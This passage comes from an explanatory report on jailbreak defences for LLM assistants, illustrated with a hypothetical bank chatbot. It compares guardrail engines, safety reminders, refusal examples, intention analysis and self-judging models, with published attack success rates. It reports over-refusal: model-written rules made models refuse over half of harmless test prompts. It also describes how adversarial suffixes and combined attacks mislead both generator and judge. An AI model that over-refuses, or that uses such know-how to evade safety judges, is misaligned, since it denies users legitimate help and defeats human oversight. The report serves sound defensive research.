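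NVIDIA compiled its own test interactions. A language model did the first round of scoring, and people checked the harder cases. The table also omits how many legitimate requests the guards refused, so the last configuration may just be stricter than the others, as the prompted rail was on ToxicChat.

### Newer versions, and checks on documents and tools

NVIDIA has rewritten Colang since 2023. Version 2.0 can run several flows at once, which helps with voice assistants and animated characters that have to speak and move at the same time. NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* still describes it as a beta and keeps version 1.0 as the default. Topical rails have the same weakness in the new version. In one of NVIDIA's examples for Colang 2.0, the software matches a greeting to a flow by its similarity to stored examples, and the model generates its own answer to any message that matches none of them.

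Many applications now bypass Colang's dialogue system. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* compares the toolkit's two engines. LLMRails runs Colang flows and most other features. IORails runs only input, output and tool checks, and it calls them directly to save time. The toolkit's recommended entry point selects IORails automatically if the developer's configuration allows it. IORails can also start the model's reply while the input check is still running, then discard the reply if the check fails. This shortens the wait for ordinary customers, but the bank still pays for the discarded replies.

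The catalogue of ready-made checks has also grown. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* lists 34 for input, 36 for output, 11 for retrieved documents, and three each for tool calls and tool results. Some connect to other companies' products, including Guardrails AI, so developers can use it together with NeMo Guardrails.

Eight of the 11 checks on retrieved documents detect or mask personal data. The other three search for patterns, look for text that bloats the model's input, or apply a classifier from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. None appears to be designed specifically to detect hidden instructions, although a developer could load a classifier trained to find them.

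Checks on tools can give stronger protection. If the assistant can transfer money, the bank could write a rule that rejects any transfer above £500, using Common Expression Language, a notation for short logical tests. Code enforces this rule exactly, as it does the two-word limit on fee names, so the rule holds even if an attacker has taken control of the model with an injected instruction. A transfer of £400 to a thief would still pass. For harder cases, the toolkit has a check that uses a language model to judge whether a tool call is safe, though that model can make mistakes.

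The bank cannot combine all of these in one configuration. According to NVIDIA, checks on individual tools run only on IORails, which supports neither retrieval rails nor dialogue flows. The toolkit raises an error if a configuration combines tool checks with either of those. An assistant that reads customers' letters and moves money needs protection at both points, so the bank's developers would have to check the letters with separate software.

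NVIDIA has also changed what happens when a check goes wrong. Before version 0.24.0, if IORails failed to parse a content-safety verdict, it could treat the verdict as a pass. The software now reports the problem. If an output check fails to run while a reply is streaming, the software blocks the reply. Every built-in check must also return an explicit decision to allow, block or alter the text, rather than a true/false value or number that the software has to interpret.

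Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but NVIDIA notes that the output rails on both engines check only the final answer. In its simplest mode, IORails returns the reasoning and the answer together, so a bank that displayed the whole result would show its customers reasoning that no output rail had checked.

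## Safety instructions and reminders placed in the prompt

Every rail in NeMo Guardrails needs software around the model, and many need extra model calls. A simpler option for the bank is to add a few sentences to the prompt.

### Reminders around the customer's message

In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) placed the user's message between two reminders. The first begins, "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!" and includes a request for a responsible answer. The second repeats the point. Using both worked better than using either alone. The method, Self-Reminder, is named after a technique psychologists use to help people keep to an intended behaviour.

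For the test, Xie and colleagues combined each of 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with each of 10 harmful requests, which gave 580 attacks. Five requests were for misinformation, and five were for other harmful material such as phishing emails and blackmail letters.

| Model | Attack success without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
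| Llama-2-13b-chat | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna-13b | 86.7% | 69.6% |

The 67.2% is high partly because Xie and colleagues kept only jailbreaks that worked on ChatGPT more than 20% of the time. The averages also hide the fact that, with the reminders, the only attacks that still succeeded on GPT-4 were requests for misinformation. It produced none of the phishing emails, blackmail letters and similar material. Xie and colleagues suggest that misinformation is harder to recognise because the request often contains no obviously malicious word.

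The reminders had little effect on ordinary language tasks. The largest loss was about four percentage points, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Xie and colleagues also tried borderline questions, such as how to buy a gun in California, in their *Supplementary Information for "Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminder"*. ChatGPT still answered, but it first stressed its responsibilities as an AI. If a bank used these reminders in its chatbot, for example, customers would probably find that preamble tiresome.

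### Examples of refusal

A developer can also show the model examples of refusals. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an in-context defence, which places one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before the user's message. The examples need not be on the same subject as the message. The paper tests the defence on Vicuna, Llama-2, Qwen and GPT-4 using AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests. Against one automatically generated attack, the examples cut the attack's success rate on Llama-2 from 21% to 0%. They added at most 2% to the computation.

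Wei and colleagues explain the effect by treating the model's replies as a mixture of two distributions, one harmful (*H*) and one safe (*S*):

*P* = *λH* + (1 − *λ*)*S*

Safety training makes *λ* small. A refusal is more likely under *S* than under *H*, by a factor of at least e^Δ, so each example in the prompt shifts the mixture towards *S*. Under their assumptions, *k* refusals reduce the odds of a reply from *H* to at most

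*λ* / (1 − *λ*) × e^(−*k*Δ)

Suppose each refusal is ten times as likely under *S*, and the harmful share *λ* is 20%. The odds start at 1 to 4, and two refusals bring them down to 1 to 400, which is a harmful share of about 0.25%. If *λ* is 99%, as it might be for a model with almost no safety training, the same two refusals reduce it only to about 50%.

An attacker can use the same mechanism to raise the odds of *H* by including examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Wei and colleagues also tested such an attack, which succeeded 81% of the time on GPT-4. Real models won't follow the formula exactly, because it assumes that earlier text changes only the balance between *H* and *S*, not what each would produce.

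### Stating the customer's intention first

Many jailbreaks hide a harmful request in a long, harmless-looking story. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) have the model identify the request before it answers. The first prompt asks for the essential intention of the message, with attention to safety, ethics and law, and requires the reply to begin, "The essential intention of the query is". The software then adds this exchange to a second prompt, which tells the model to keep the intention in mind and answer without unsafe content. The prompt mentions a safety policy but doesn't spell it out, because Zhang and colleagues found that the drawbacks of including the details far outweighed the benefits.

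The analysis is a form of reflection, but it does not produce a verdict that software could act on. The model can correctly describe a harmful intention and still help carry it out.

Zhang and colleagues compared the three defences on the same attacks. Three sets of attacks came from jailbreaks written by people or built around fictional scenes, and two came from automatic search. The table gives average attack success rates, which exclude one of the automatic attacks for the last three models.

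| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | In-context defence | Intention analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 72.5% | 21.9% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0% | 48.0% | 32.4% | 2.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 82.1% | 49.8% | 53.0% | 1.1% |
| MPT-30B | 70.0% | 51.3% | 45.6% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 60.0% | 5.4% | 29.2% | 3.7% |
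| GPT-3.5 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

GPT-3.5's starting rate is 4% here but 67% in the test by Xie and colleagues, who used an earlier version of the model and different attacks. Rates from separate tests therefore can't be compared, even for a model with the same name.

For four of the five attack sets, Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as safe if it contained a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". This method can miss harmful replies that begin with an apology, and it counts harmless replies without a refusal phrase as successful attacks.

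Intention analysis also has greater drawbacks than a reminder. It made the models between 18% and 70% slower on the attacks. It lowered some models' scores on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. Llama-3 fell from 78.8% to 69.6% and DeepSeek from 86.4% to 78.6%, although Zhang and colleagues say that the method doesn't compromise helpfulness. The other models' scores changed less, and Vicuna-13B's improved slightly.

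### Why the model's safety training matters

Reminders and refusal examples almost eliminated successful attacks on the two Llama models, but between a third and a half still worked on Vicuna and MPT. Xie and colleagues, who also saw the smallest relative improvement on Vicuna, explain that a reminder can only bring back values the model has already learned. When a jailbreak makes a trained refusal less likely, the reminder makes it more likely again, but it can do little if training never produced the refusal.

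Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024), in *Break the Breakout*, tested refusal examples and reminders on Starling and Zephyr, which they describe as not safety-aligned. They used 619 jailbreak prompts and had a separate model judge the replies. On Starling, attacks succeeded 74% of the time without a defence, 55% with refusal examples and 49% with reminders. On Zephyr, the rates were 80%, 63% and 64%. On Llama-2-chat, which has had safety training, 12% of attacks succeeded without any added text. This is a reason for a bank to choose a safer model over a better reminder.

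Intention analysis seems to be an exception, since it cut the success rate of attacks on Vicuna-7B from 79% to 2.9%. Perhaps even a weakly trained model often refuses once the harmful request is stated plainly. Kim and colleagues didn't test the method, so their results neither confirm nor contradict this.

Safety training doesn't make reminders reliable, because a jailbreak in the same prompt can counteract them. Xie and colleagues also tried to get ChatGPT to reveal people's email addresses. For addresses at one company, reminders cut the success rate of a single jailbreak prompt from 63% to 21%, but they cut the success rate of a multi-step attack only from 93% to 80%. They suspect the multi-step attack weakens the reminder because it includes a made-up statement in which ChatGPT accepts its new role. They also wrote two attacks against their reminders and found the defence generally robust,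 though two hand-written attacks are a weak test.

A reminder's effect can depend on which harmful questions the testers choose. *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested Self-Reminder on GPT-3.5 against an attack that combines several techniques. The reminder lowered the attack's success rate from 85% to 83% on one set of five harmful questions, and from 82% to 12% on another five.

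When a reminder fails, only a separate check such as an output rail can still stop the reply. This also applies to reminders against prompt injections, such as Google DeepMind's Warning defence. *Self-Guard* (2023) instead trains the model to tag its own reply as harmful or harmless, and software can then act on the tag.

### Rules that a model writes from its failures

Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 revise their hand-written reminder using feedback from a separate set of attacks, and the revised version worked better. Zhou and colleagues' In-Context Adversarial Game extends this approach by having one model improve the attacks while another improves the system prompt.

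The game starts with 80 known jailbreaks, which an evaluator model sorts into successes and failures. For each success, an assistant model writes a similar but less harmful prompt that the defended model refuses. The assistant model then compares the two prompts, identifies why the jailbreak succeeded, and proposes an instruction to prevent it. The software tries the jailbreak again with that instruction in place and allows up to three rounds of reflection. The assistant model merges the instructions that worked into a list of rules, which becomes the new system prompt. It also reflects on harmless prompts that the defended model wrongly refused. The attacking model rewrites failed jailbreaks for the next round.

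Reflection here happens before any customer uses the assistant, and it produces the rules that a developer would normally write. But no software enforces these rules, and some make little sense as prompt text. One system prompt for Mistral has 18 rules, including multi-factor authentication and real-time monitoring. A prompt for GPT-3.5 requires human review of suspicious messages. A model cannot do any of this just because its prompt mentions it. The bank would have to build those checks as rails. Otherwise, the rules can only serve as a longer reminder.

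Zhou and colleagues tested the rules with ten types of attack. The "first rules" in the table come from reflection on the original 80 jailbreaks, before the attacking model took part.

| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | First rules | Rules after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40.7% | 23.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.5% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.6% | 64.5% | 57.3% | 58.5% |
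| Vicuna-7B | 64.5% | 55.2% | 55.7% | 50.6% |

The rules worked very well on GPT-3.5, but more than half of the attacks still worked on Mistral and Vicuna. Zhou and colleagues think these two models struggle to follow complicated rules. Most of the benefit came from the first rules. Ten rounds against an improving attacker improved Vicuna's result by another five percentage points, but barely changed GPT-3.5's and slightly worsened Mistral's. The contest that gives the method its name therefore seems to matter less than the reflection.

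Rules written for one model usually worked on another, with attack success only 2.9 percentage points higher on average. There were exceptions. With the rules written for Vicuna, for example, 12% of attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded. Each round took one or two hours on a single graphics card, and the only overhead after that would be a longer prompt.

The rules also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. On 200 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of excessive caution, GPT-3.5 refused 32.5% without a defence, 37% with Self-Reminder and 55% with the final rules. The other three models refused between 50% and 54% with the final rules. Accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who looked only at that test would miss the problem.

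### Tests on newer models

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested several existing defences, including Self-Reminder, on four models that accept both images and text, the newest of which was Qwen3-VL-32B. In some test cases, the picture makes a harmless question dangerous, as when a user asks about practising a swing and the photograph shows an office. The existing defences tended either to miss such dangers or to refuse too many harmless requests. One defence that adds safety instructions to the prompt often caught more of the dangerous cases, but it also made the models refuse substantially more harmless requests. A general instruction to be careful doesn't help a model work out what in the picture is dangerous, which may explain why it improves safety mainly through extra refusals.

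*Reactivating Alignment* (2026) tested intention analysis on Qwen-2.5-14b and Llama-3.1-8b. The method did well overall but poorly against two kinds of complex jailbreak. One was AutoDAN, which had succeeded at most 10.5% of the time against intention analysis in the test by Zhang and colleagues. In one failure shown in the paper, the prompt contains both the instruction to analyse the message and the message itself, and the jailbreak overrides the instruction. The two-step version could fail the same way, since its first prompt also contains both.

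Neither comparison included a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Such a model may identify the customer's intention without a special prompt, so a reminder might add little, or it might apply a reminder more consistently. Testing a model with good safety training on a fixed set of old jailbreaks is unlikely to show which is true. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, Llama-3 let through only 1.5% of the attacks with no defence, so a reminder could have lowered the rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

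## Asking a model whether a prompt or reply is harmful

A reminder is in the same prompt as the jailbreak, so the jailbreak can override it. Self-examination puts the safety question in a separate prompt, as do the yes/no rails in NeMo Guardrails. If a jailbreak gets the bank's assistant to write the phishing email, the software prompts a judge model, which may be a copy of the model that wrote the email, to classify it as harmful or not. If the email is classified as harmful, the customer gets a refusal instead.

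The method depends on a model being better at recognising harmful text than at refusing to write it. This is plausible because a jailbreak is designed to make the generator comply with a request, while the judge only has to classify text. If the judge receives only the reply, its input also excludes the jailbreak prompt.

### The 2023 test on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

In LLM Self Defense, the model judging a reply must answer either "Yes, this is harmful" or "No, this is not harmful". Phute and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each judge all 200 replies, their own and the other model's, with the question either before or after the reply.

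| Judge | Writer of the replies | Harmful replies caught, question before / after | Benign replies flagged, question before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 96% / 98% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 96% / 98% | 42% / 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% / 100% | 80% / 38% |

Both judges caught nearly all the harmful replies, but Llama 2 also flagged many benign ones. When the question came before the reply, Llama 2 flagged 42% of its own benign replies, including one to a request for steps to open a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues suggest that reading the question first biased the model towards finding harm. Moving the question to the end cut the rate to 9%, but the model still flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's benign replies, which is too high for a bank to accept.

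The harmful replies were probably easier to judge than those in real traffic. For Llama 2, Phute and colleagues picked explicitly harmful ones by hand, because the model sometimes adopted the tone of a harmful answer without giving any harmful content. They also sorted the verdicts into yes and no by hand, since Llama 2 didn't always follow the required format. A bank's software would have to sort the verdicts automatically. Phute and colleagues suggest forcing a yes or no by adjusting the probabilities of those words.

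The test left out adaptive attacks and an important static attack, the adversarial suffix. An adversarial suffix is a string of text, found by automatic search, that is added to the end of a harmful request to make a model comply. Phute and colleagues tried to reproduce a published version, but the search was unstable and never produced a working suffix.

### Judging the prompt, the reply or both

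In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of judge using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, with adversarial suffixes found for each generator.

A judge that reads only the prompt uses the least compute, but the attacker writes all the text it evaluates. If the judge reads only the reply, it receives no text directly from the attacker. Reading both gives the judge the most context but uses the most compute.

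Without a judge, the suffixes worked on 95% of requests to Vicuna-7B, 89% to Mistral-7B and 45% to Llama-2. Almost any general model used as a judge brought these rates close to zero, whether it read the prompt or the reply. When Vicuna judged its own prompts, for example, the rate fell from 95% to 0%. Commercial moderation services did far worse. When three of them were tested separately on Vicuna's replies, between 56% and 86% of the attacks still succeeded. Brown and colleagues scored the attacks by checking for refusal words, so these rates may be too high.

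The judges may have been reacting partly to the suffix itself, which usually looks like gibberish. Brown and colleagues also tested 100 harmless requests. Vicuna flagged 2% of them unaltered, but 91% when they ended with the meaningless string that the suffix search starts from. Llama-3 and GPT-4 flagged none in either form. When the requests ended with a finished suffix instead, Llama-3 flagged all of them and GPT-4 flagged 68%. The judges also recognised harmful requests with no suffix, so they did more than detect odd text. But the near-zero rates are weak evidence about jailbreaks written in fluent English.

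### Attacks aimed at the judge

Brown and colleagues then attacked the generator and the judge together. For judges that read the prompt, they searched for suffixes that would mislead both models. For judges that read the reply, they used an attack that makes the generator include text in its reply that is designed to mislead the judge. The table gives the most successful attack for each arrangement when Vicuna was both generator and judge.

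| What the judge read | Success of the attack on the generator only | Attack on both: harmful replies before the judge | Attack on both: harmful replies after the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0% | 61% | 59% |
| Reply | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Both | 3% | 57% | 49% |

The judge that read only replies stopped none of the harmful ones, so withholding the prompt from it gave no protection in this test. Adding the prompt to the judge's input helped with Vicuna but not with Llama-2. When Llama-2 was both generator and judge, the best attacks succeeded 27% of the time if the judge read only the prompt, 21% if it read only the reply and 37% if it read both.

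Brown and colleagues point out that a defended model always did better than an undefended one, and this holds for every figure above. Attacks are harder when they have to mislead two models at once. Only 57% to 67% of Vicuna's replies were harmful before the judge saw them, down from 95%, so much of the remaining protection came from the harder task and little from the judge's verdicts. Brown and colleagues also say that their attacks are baseline demonstrations and not the strongest possible.

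The judge from LLM Self Defense did no better when Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) attacked it directly in *SelfDefend*. A suffix attack misled it 99% of the time, and an attack that needs no access to the model's internals misled it 82% of the time. These rates are for the judge alone. In normal use, the judge reads the generator's reply, which an attacker can influence but not write, so the whole system would be harder to attack.

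### A second copy that runs in parallel

SelfDefend, which Wang and colleagues propose, shortens the customer's wait much as IORails does, by sending the message to two models at the same time. One writes the reply, which the software holds back while the other judges the message. If the second model answers "No", meaning no problem, the software releases the reply. Otherwise the customer gets a refusal that quotes the part of the request that broke the safety policy.

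The idea goes back to *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner*, in which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that every jailbreak must include the harmful request somewhere in the prompt, and that a model can find it there. Their evidence was a few examples tried by hand. Later attacks weakened the argument by splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces or only hinting at it.

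SelfDefend has two versions of the question. The direct version asks the judge to copy out any part of the message that might violate its safety policies or show an intention to jailbreak. The intent version, which includes two worked examples, asks the judge to summarise in one sentence what the user really wants and then decide whether that breaks the policy. Unlike the intention analysis in the previous section, this version ends in a verdict that software can act on.

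Wang and colleagues tested both versions against ten kinds of attack, with the same model as generator and judge. Averaged over the ten, the attack success rates were:

| Set-up | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 65.5% | 31.5% |
| Direct question | 59.8% | 5.0% |
| Intent question | 23.6% | 9.4% |

Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether a prompt was harmful hardly helped. It missed 98% of the jailbreaks that people had written and shared online, although it complied with only 26% of them when asked to answer. So a model is not always better at recognising harm than at refusing. GPT-4 was much better at recognising harm and, unlike GPT-3.5, probably didn't need to summarise the prompt's intention first.

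GPT-4 answered 94.6% of 805 ordinary prompts when a judge was asked the direct question, compared with 97.3% without a judge. The judge usually finished before the generator, so in three of the four set-ups more than 95% of ordinary prompts had no extra delay. The bank would still pay for a second model call on every message.

To reduce the cost, Wang and colleagues trained small judges based on Llama-2-7B, one for each question, to imitate GPT-4's verdicts on about 39,000 prompts. Two direct attacks had misled the LLM Self Defense judge 99% and 82% of the time. Against the trained judges, the first succeeded at most 9% of the time and the second 0%. When a single prompt contained separate attacks on the generator and the judge, between 1% and 32% of attempts got past the complete system. The highest rate came from the suffix attack on the version with the direct question. With the intent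 question, at most 4% got through.

### When the generator and the judge fail together

A harmful reply reaches the customer only if the generator writes it and the judge misses it. For any particular attack, the probability is

P(harm delivered) = P(harmful reply) × P(judge misses it | harmful reply from this attack)

The vertical bar means "given". If an attack gets a harmful reply 40% of the time and the judge misses 2% of those replies, a harmful reply reaches the customer in 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.8% of attempts. If the same attack also misleads the judge half the time, the rate rises to 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, 25 times as high, even though the generator is no weaker.

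Phute and colleagues tested their judge on replies that earlier attacks had produced, and its miss rate was 2% or lower when the question came after the text. A developer can multiply that figure by a new attack's success rate only if the new attack's replies are equally easy to judge. In the test where Vicuna judged its own replies, its miss rate was close to zero under the old attack and 100% under the new one.

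The generator and the judge can fail together even when nobody has targeted the judge. Wang and colleagues' SelfDefend results can be used to check for this, since they report how often the generator failed, how often the judge failed and how often both did. The table gives their results for GPT-4 with the direct question. The last column is the product of the first two rates, which is the expected rate of joint failure if the two fail independently.

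| Kind of attack | Generator complied | Judge missed it | Both failed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts rewritten repeatedly by another model | 33% | 11% | 10% | 3.6% |
| A similar attack that explores several rewrites | 31% | 10% | 8% | 3.1% |
| Request split into harmless-looking pieces | 74% | 5% | 4% | 3.7% |
| Request replaced by clues | 90% | 27% | 26% | 24.3% |
| Request translated into Bengali | 7.6% | 14.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% |

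In the first row, the judge missed 11 of the 100 prompts, and the generator complied with 10 of those 11. Among all the prompts the generator complied with, the judge missed 30%, nearly three times its overall rate. The second row is similar. The other three rows are close to what we would expect if the judge and generator failed independently, though the fourth has the highest rate of delivered harm because the generator complied with almost every prompt, including those the judge missed.

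The overlap in the first two rows may exist because the rewriting disguised requests in a way that misled both copies of GPT-4, or because it softened some requests so much that they were no longer harmful and both copies were right to let them through. Wang and colleagues' figures can't distinguish these explanations because, for every attack in the table except the Bengali one, they counted the attack as successful if the reply had no refusal words. With only 100 prompts per attack, the exact ratios are also uncertain.

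A developer should run the attack on the complete system and count the harmful replies, because multiplying two rates from separate tests can make the system look several times safer than it is.

### Using the same model or a different one

If the judge is a copy of the generator, attacks that mislead one may often mislead the other. When Brown and colleagues aimed a combined suffix at Vicuna as both generator and judge, the judge reduced the rate of harmful replies only from 57% to 49%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the same suffix succeeded 1% of the time. Their most successful attack against GPT-4 succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 21% for the same attack with Vicuna as the judge.

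GPT-4 had two advantages in that comparison that did not come from being a different model: it is much more capable than Vicuna, and the attack had been built for Vicuna. An attacker who optimised against GPT-4's verdicts might do better. A judge that attackers can't query or copy would make this harder, but they could still infer some of its verdicts by watching which prompts the assistant refuses.

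Using a different model as the judge can also give worse results. Wang and colleagues trained a small judge almost entirely on English examples. When it protected GPT-4, it missed 72% of the Bengali prompts with the direct question, whereas GPT-4 had missed 14%. A judge that understands less than the generator can miss harmful requests that only the generator understands. In Phute and colleagues' tests, the judge's ability mattered more than whether it had written the text. GPT-3.5 judged Llama 2's replies perfectly, but Llama 2 wrongly flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's benign replies.

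So the best choice is probably a judge from another family that is at least as capable as the generator in every language and format the assistant accepts. This may be expensive. A bank that can afford only a small guard model could combine that model with a copy of the generator and refuse if either flags harm. Wang and colleagues tried a related arrangement in which both of their trained judges checked each prompt. The pair missed no more than either judge alone on any of the ten attacks when protecting GPT-4, but the system also refused ordinary prompts slightly more often.

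### Reading probabilities in place of a written verdict

A judge's written "No" doesn't show whether the model gave that word a probability of 99% or 51%, so the software would treat both cases the same. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead ask the judge to grade a prompt from 0 to 100 and read the probability it assigns to each number. By default, the judge is the same model that will answer the prompt.

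The software asks two questions, one about how malicious the prompt is and one about how benign. For each, it takes an average of the numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If *s*⁺ is the average for malice and *s*⁻ the average for benignness, the final score is

*s* = ½*s*⁺ + ½(100 − *s*⁻)

and the software blocks the prompt if *s* is above 50. Suppose the request for a phishing email gets a malice grade of 90 with probability 70% and 60 with probability 30%. Then *s*⁺ is 81. If the benignness grades average 16, the score is ½ × 81 + ½ × 84 = 82.5, and the software refuses. Before averaging, it also drops the least likely numbers, keeping about a fifth of the scale, so that many tiny probabilities can't shift the result.

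The malice and benignness questions both come with graded examples, which show the model where different kinds of request belong on the scale. Zhang and colleagues found the examples essential. On Llama-3-8B, the judge passed 2.5% of jailbreaks with them and 70% without them. Each question also corrects the other's errors. With only the malice question, the judge flagged 29% of harmless prompts, and with only the benignness question, it passed 48% of jailbreaks.

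They also prove a limit on how far a score can stray from the true grade under the developer's safety policy:

|score − true grade| ≤ *ξ*₁ + *ξ*₂ + 100(*ε* + *η*)

Here *ξ*₁ covers wrong grades in the examples, *ξ*₂ covers mismatches in how the model uses the scale, *ε* covers failure to learn the policy from the examples, and *η* covers the model's approximation error. If *ε* and *η* add up to 0.1, the limit is at least 10 points. The result explains what good examples should achieve, but it gives a developer no guarantee unless someone can measure the errors.

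Zhang and colleagues tested SelfGrader on six sets of jailbreak prompts (2,215 in total) and four sets of harmless prompts (2,119 in total). The table gives averages over the sets.

| Model | Attack success without SelfGrader | Attack success with it | Jailbreaks the judge passed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 54.9% | 7.5% | 18.5% | 0.5% |
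| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The result for Vicuna is much weaker: it let through 55% of the jailbreaks that people had written by hand. The test used a ten-point scale because Vicuna's vocabulary has single tokens only for the digits 0 to 9. The scale can't fully explain the weaker result, since Llama-3 let through only 11% of jailbreaks even with a two-point scale, so Vicuna is probably a worse judge.

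On Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, the judge made no mistakes on either jailbreaks or harmless prompts. But even without the judge, the model gave harmful replies to only about one jailbreak in a thousand, so the judge had almost nothing to prevent. The judge also made no mistakes with the older Qwen2.5-7B. Perfect scores on more than 4,000 prompts are unusual, especially when the harmless prompts include 1,000 chosen because they look harmful, so someone else should repeat the test.

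The same test also evaluated SelfDefend independently. When protecting Llama-3, its judges let through 44% of jailbreaks with the direct question and 30% with the intent question. Attacks spread over several messages were the most effective, and the direct question missed 88% of them. Wang and colleagues had not included any attacks of this kind among the ten they tested.

Three attacks that adapted to feedback from the model and the guard succeeded 51% of the time on average against Llama-3 alone and 2.7% with SelfGrader, where the most successful reached 6%. Zhang and colleagues also searched for suffixes that would make the judge give a grade of 0, and none of the resulting prompts got through. This is weaker evidence, because the same kind of search didn't noticeably help against Llama Guard or SelfDefend either. The researchers suggest that the judge's long prompt dilutes the effect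 of the suffix. An attack that optimises the final score directly, across both questions, would be a harder test.

SelfGrader adds about 0.8 seconds on Llama-3 and needs no training. Like grammar-constrained decoding, it needs access to the model's probabilities. A bank that can't get these from its provider could run a separate judge model instead.

### Checking pictures

A harmful request can also arrive as an image, such as a photograph of a note asking for a phishing email. A judge that reads only text can't detect it. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that SelfDefend could not handle jailbreaks made entirely of images or sounds. When a system generates images, a text judge can check the prompt, but an innocent prompt may still produce a harmful image, so checking the output requires a judge that can interpret images.

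Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, studied vision-language models, which accept pictures and text and reply in text. Developers usually build these by connecting an image-processing component to a language model that already has safety training. Adding a picture seems to make that training less effective. They gave five models 1,110 malicious questions, each with a harmless picture that the model didn't need in order to answer. All five gave harmless replies nearly 100% of the time without the pictures, but four of them did so only about 20% of the time with the pictures.

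The models could still judge replies well. Gou and colleagues collected 500 safe and 500 unsafe replies from one of the five models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and asked all five to classify the replies. LLaVA and one other model were right more than 95% of the time, and including the picture in the prompt made little difference. In this study, the models were much better at recognising harm than at refusing to produce it.

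Their method, ECSO, uses this in four steps:

1. The model answers the question with the picture, as usual.
2. The same model judges whether its answer is harmful. If not, the user receives it.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model describes the picture in words, concentrating on what the question needs.
4. The model answers again from the description alone, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

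When the judge flags a reply, the model tries again under safer conditions instead of giving a fixed refusal. If the judge was wrong, the user still gets an answer, though it may lack details from the picture.

The table shows results for LLaVA on MM-SafetyBench, a collection in which the harmful content is mostly in the picture.

| Harmful content in the picture | Harmless replies, model alone | Harmless replies, with ECSO |
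|---|---|---|
| Generated image | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| Written words | 48% | 90.3% |
| Generated image with written words | 49% | 86.4% |

The 48% and 49% are averages of the figures that Gou and colleagues report for the eight scenarios. The paper gives 31.7% and 32.1% instead, but these don't match its scenario figures or its stated improvements. ECSO also raised the share of harmless replies on the 1,110 malicious questions by 71.3 percentage points. Gou and colleagues report that it maintained performance on ordinary tasks.

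Some of the improvement comes from the final instruction rather than the judge. For generated images, ECSO did better than the same model given the questions as text only, whose replies were harmless 81.9% of the time. Gou and colleagues attribute this to the words "HARMLESS and ETHICAL" in the final prompt.

The method also depends on the underlying language model refusing once the picture is removed. Gou and colleagues left five of MM-SafetyBench's 13 scenarios out of their main results because even text-only models handled them badly. Removing the picture can't restore refusals in those scenarios because safety training never taught the model to refuse them.

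## Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its reply

ECSO lets a model answer again after its first reply is judged unsafe, but the model gets no explanation of what was wrong with that reply. In self-critique, the model writes this explanation itself and uses it to rewrite the reply.

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant, "Why did you decline my card in Lisbon?" The bank has a principle that replies should be polite and shouldn't blame the customer. The loop could go like this:

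1. **Draft.** The model writes, "You didn't tell us you were travelling, so we blocked the payment. Read the terms next time."
2. **Critique.** The software sends back the question and the draft with the principle, and asks for specific faults. The model writes that the first sentence blames the customer and the second is rude.
3. **Revision.** The software adds the critique and asks for a rewrite. The model writes, "I'm sorry about the trouble. We blocked the payment because it came from a new country. You can unblock your card in the app."
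4. **Stop rule.** The software asks for another critique. If the model finds no fault, the customer gets the revision. Otherwise the loop continues, up to a limit of perhaps three rounds.

The customer waits for four model calls instead of one. The revision also adds the claim that the app can unblock a card. If the app can't, the rewrite has fixed the tone but added a mistake that a critique about politeness will probably miss.

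### From training data to a run-time method

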